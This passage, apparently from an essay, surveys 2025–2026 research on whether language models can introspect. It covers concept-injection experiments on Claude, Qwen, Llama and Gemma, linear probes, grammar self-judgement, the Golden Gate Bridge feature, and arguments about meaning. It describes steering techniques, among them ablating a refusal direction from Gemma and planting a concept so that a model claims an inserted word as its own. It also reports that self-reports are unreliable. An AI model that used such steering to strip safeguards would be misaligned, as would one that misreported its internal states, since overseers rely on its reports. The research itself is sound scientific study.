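Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tested for grounding by changing a model's internal state. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the word, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The resulting pattern roughly represented the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word, since otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own output.

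Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the injection layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

In one failed trial, researchers injected the concept "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the answer but was hidden from the model, though not from the researchers who had put it there.

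In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights. The models were much better at reporting that something had happened than at naming it. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" about three quarters of the time. Wrong guesses also came early, around the twelfth word of the answer, while correct ones could take until about the forty-third. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content, and then guess. If this is right, success at detection shows little about whether a model can tell what its own states mean.

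Some of the detections may not be genuine. With a concept injected at one of the better settings, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported injections more often than that, so a tendency to agree can't explain all of those reports. The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 control trials on Qwen. A model with a 9% false alarm rate would still have about a 6% chance of giving none.

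In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had seemed good at detecting injections often reported one in these trials too, although nothing had been injected. Even when the models had a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably tell prompt changes from injections. They may therefore have been reacting to anything odd rather than specifically monitoring their own states.

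Training strongly affects what models report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers removed from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the pattern of activity that leads it to refuse requests. They suspected that training in refusal had taught it to deny having thoughts. It then detected many more injections, at the cost of some false alarms:

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms | Source |
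|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |

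What a model reads can also affect how accurately it reports its internal state. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers showed clear signs of the injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's denial can therefore be wrong even when it contains the information needed to correct it.

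### Information that never reaches the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found the sharpest contrast of this kind. The study altered the internal computation of eight fairly small open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 11,000 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, someone using the models' answers to guess which run was altered would be right 50.07% of the time, no better than chance. Yet a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, could detect the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another.

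The models could have used this information, since one that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Another model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence after an alteration. Judging by their answers, these models did not detect the change, but an outsider with the right instrument could.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution in comparing language models to the alexic patients who could sort words they denied being able to read. The researchers altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model, which sentence they had altered. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change in the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it a few layers later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A linear probe found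 the sentence 99.1% of the time when the change was in the first layer.

They then tried the probe on the same network before training, when its weights were random. It was right 37.2% of the time, well above chance. Nobody thinks a random network understands anything, so a probe can find information in a system that doesn't understand it. Ferrara's result therefore shows that a model can fail to report information it contains, but not that the model unconsciously knew it. The case for unconscious knowledge is stronger for the alexic patients, because they used the hidden meaning.

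The results may vary so much because the experiments used different models and different kinds of change. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is mixed. Larger and newer models may do better. But the changes in these experiments were all artificial, and a model that could detect every one might still be unable to tell whether it understood the word "hamburger".

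### Judging sentences

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, come closer to that question because they left the models' internal states alone and asked about language. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, and this gives a direct measure of which sentence *S*₁ or *S*₂ it favours:

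preference for *S*₁ = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂).

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. The fair comparison is with a very similar model, such as a copy that differs only in the random numbers its training began with, because any model's answers will probably match its own probabilities better than those of a very different model. If the answers match the similar model's probabilities equally well, the model may know a lot about grammar, but its answers don't show any special knowledge of itself.

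The models did well at picking the grammatical sentence by either method. But their answers matched their own probabilities no better than expected from the similarity between models, and the correlation was never above 0.25. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result.

This suggests that the knowledge guiding what a model writes is at least partly hidden from the model itself, although researchers can infer it from the model's probabilities. People can't usually state the rule behind the "g" in "finger" and "singer", but their judgements about which pronunciation sounds right normally reflect how they talk. The models' judgements seem to draw on other knowledge, perhaps learned from people discussing grammar. This other knowledge is real, because the largest models' answers were more accurate than their probabilities. However, the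 experiment mostly tests the form of sentences, and a model could lack access to its own grammar and still know what the sentences mean.

### Looking for concepts inside

If a model's reports about itself are unreliable, it makes sense to examine its mechanism. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as a grasp of connections. They think a model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of one thing. The next level in their account is a grasp of facts, followed by a grasp of the principles behind many facts.

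Their best example of conceptual understanding is a *feature*, a particular pattern of activations, that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active when the model received a picture of the bridge or text that mentioned it, in several languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". It seemed specific to that bridge, rather than to bridges or landmarks in general, because it reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge and responded weakly, if at all, to similar things.

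A sceptic can still say that the feature is merely correlated with the bridge, as a barometer is with the weather. So the researchers changed it. They held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. Normally Claude answered that it was an AI and had none, but now it declared "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Moving a barometer's needle doesn't bring rain, whereas changing the feature changed what the model wrote about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that it does some of the work that a concept does for people. (The experiment also gives another reason not to rely on what a model says about itself.)

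Searle could accept all of this. His rule book might have a page that the operator consults only when the bridge comes up, and altering that page would fill the answers with references to the bridge. But the feature does count against the view that the model merely repeats strings of words that often occur together, because it responds to descriptions of the bridge that have no words in common, and to pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models also rely on memorised text and crude shortcuts, so a model may understand one question and answer the next without understanding it.

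On their view, no single multiplication in the model reveals conceptual understanding, but researchers can still detect it. Someone could accept every such finding and still insist that a perfectly fluent model didn't *really* understand. Real understanding would then be hidden from everyone outside the model, as with philosophical zombies, and no experiment of this kind could provide evidence about it.

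### Which bat is stuck in the window

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye think there is no meaning in a model's output to begin with. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions.
2. Language models don't have these intentions.
3. Therefore what they produce has no literal meaning.

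Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first step with the example of a woman called Sita, who points out an object by saying, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that her statement is false, even though her listeners take her to mean the equipment. Her intention therefore seems to settle which kind of bat she was talking about. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car or footwear, depending on whether she is speaking British or Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any set of sounds or marks could have meant something else.

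Content externalists may answer that a model can borrow its meanings from the people who wrote its training text, as Putnam borrowed the meaning of "elm". This answer helps less with "bat", since English speakers use the word for both an animal and a piece of sports equipment, and something has to determine which use the model is borrowing.

The second step is harder to defend. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, then adds that someone should open the window at dusk and keep the cat away. Something in the model must have made it continue with the animal in mind rather than a cricket bat. If researchers found that a feature for the animal was already active when the model wrote "bat", functionalists would probably say that this state played the role of an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a state that only steers the next words isn't an intention to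 refer to anything, in which case the disagreement would be about what an intention is.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared, which is how we expect people to judge what they meant to say. However, the model was wrong about where that state had come from, and the planted concept may have been only an inclination to write the word.

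If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, nothing is hidden in any of the three senses, because the model's output has no meaning for it to overlook. They accept that people can still learn true things from that output. But their conclusion also applies to ChatGPT's statement that it doesn't truly understand, which would be meaningless and therefore neither an honest admission nor a false one.
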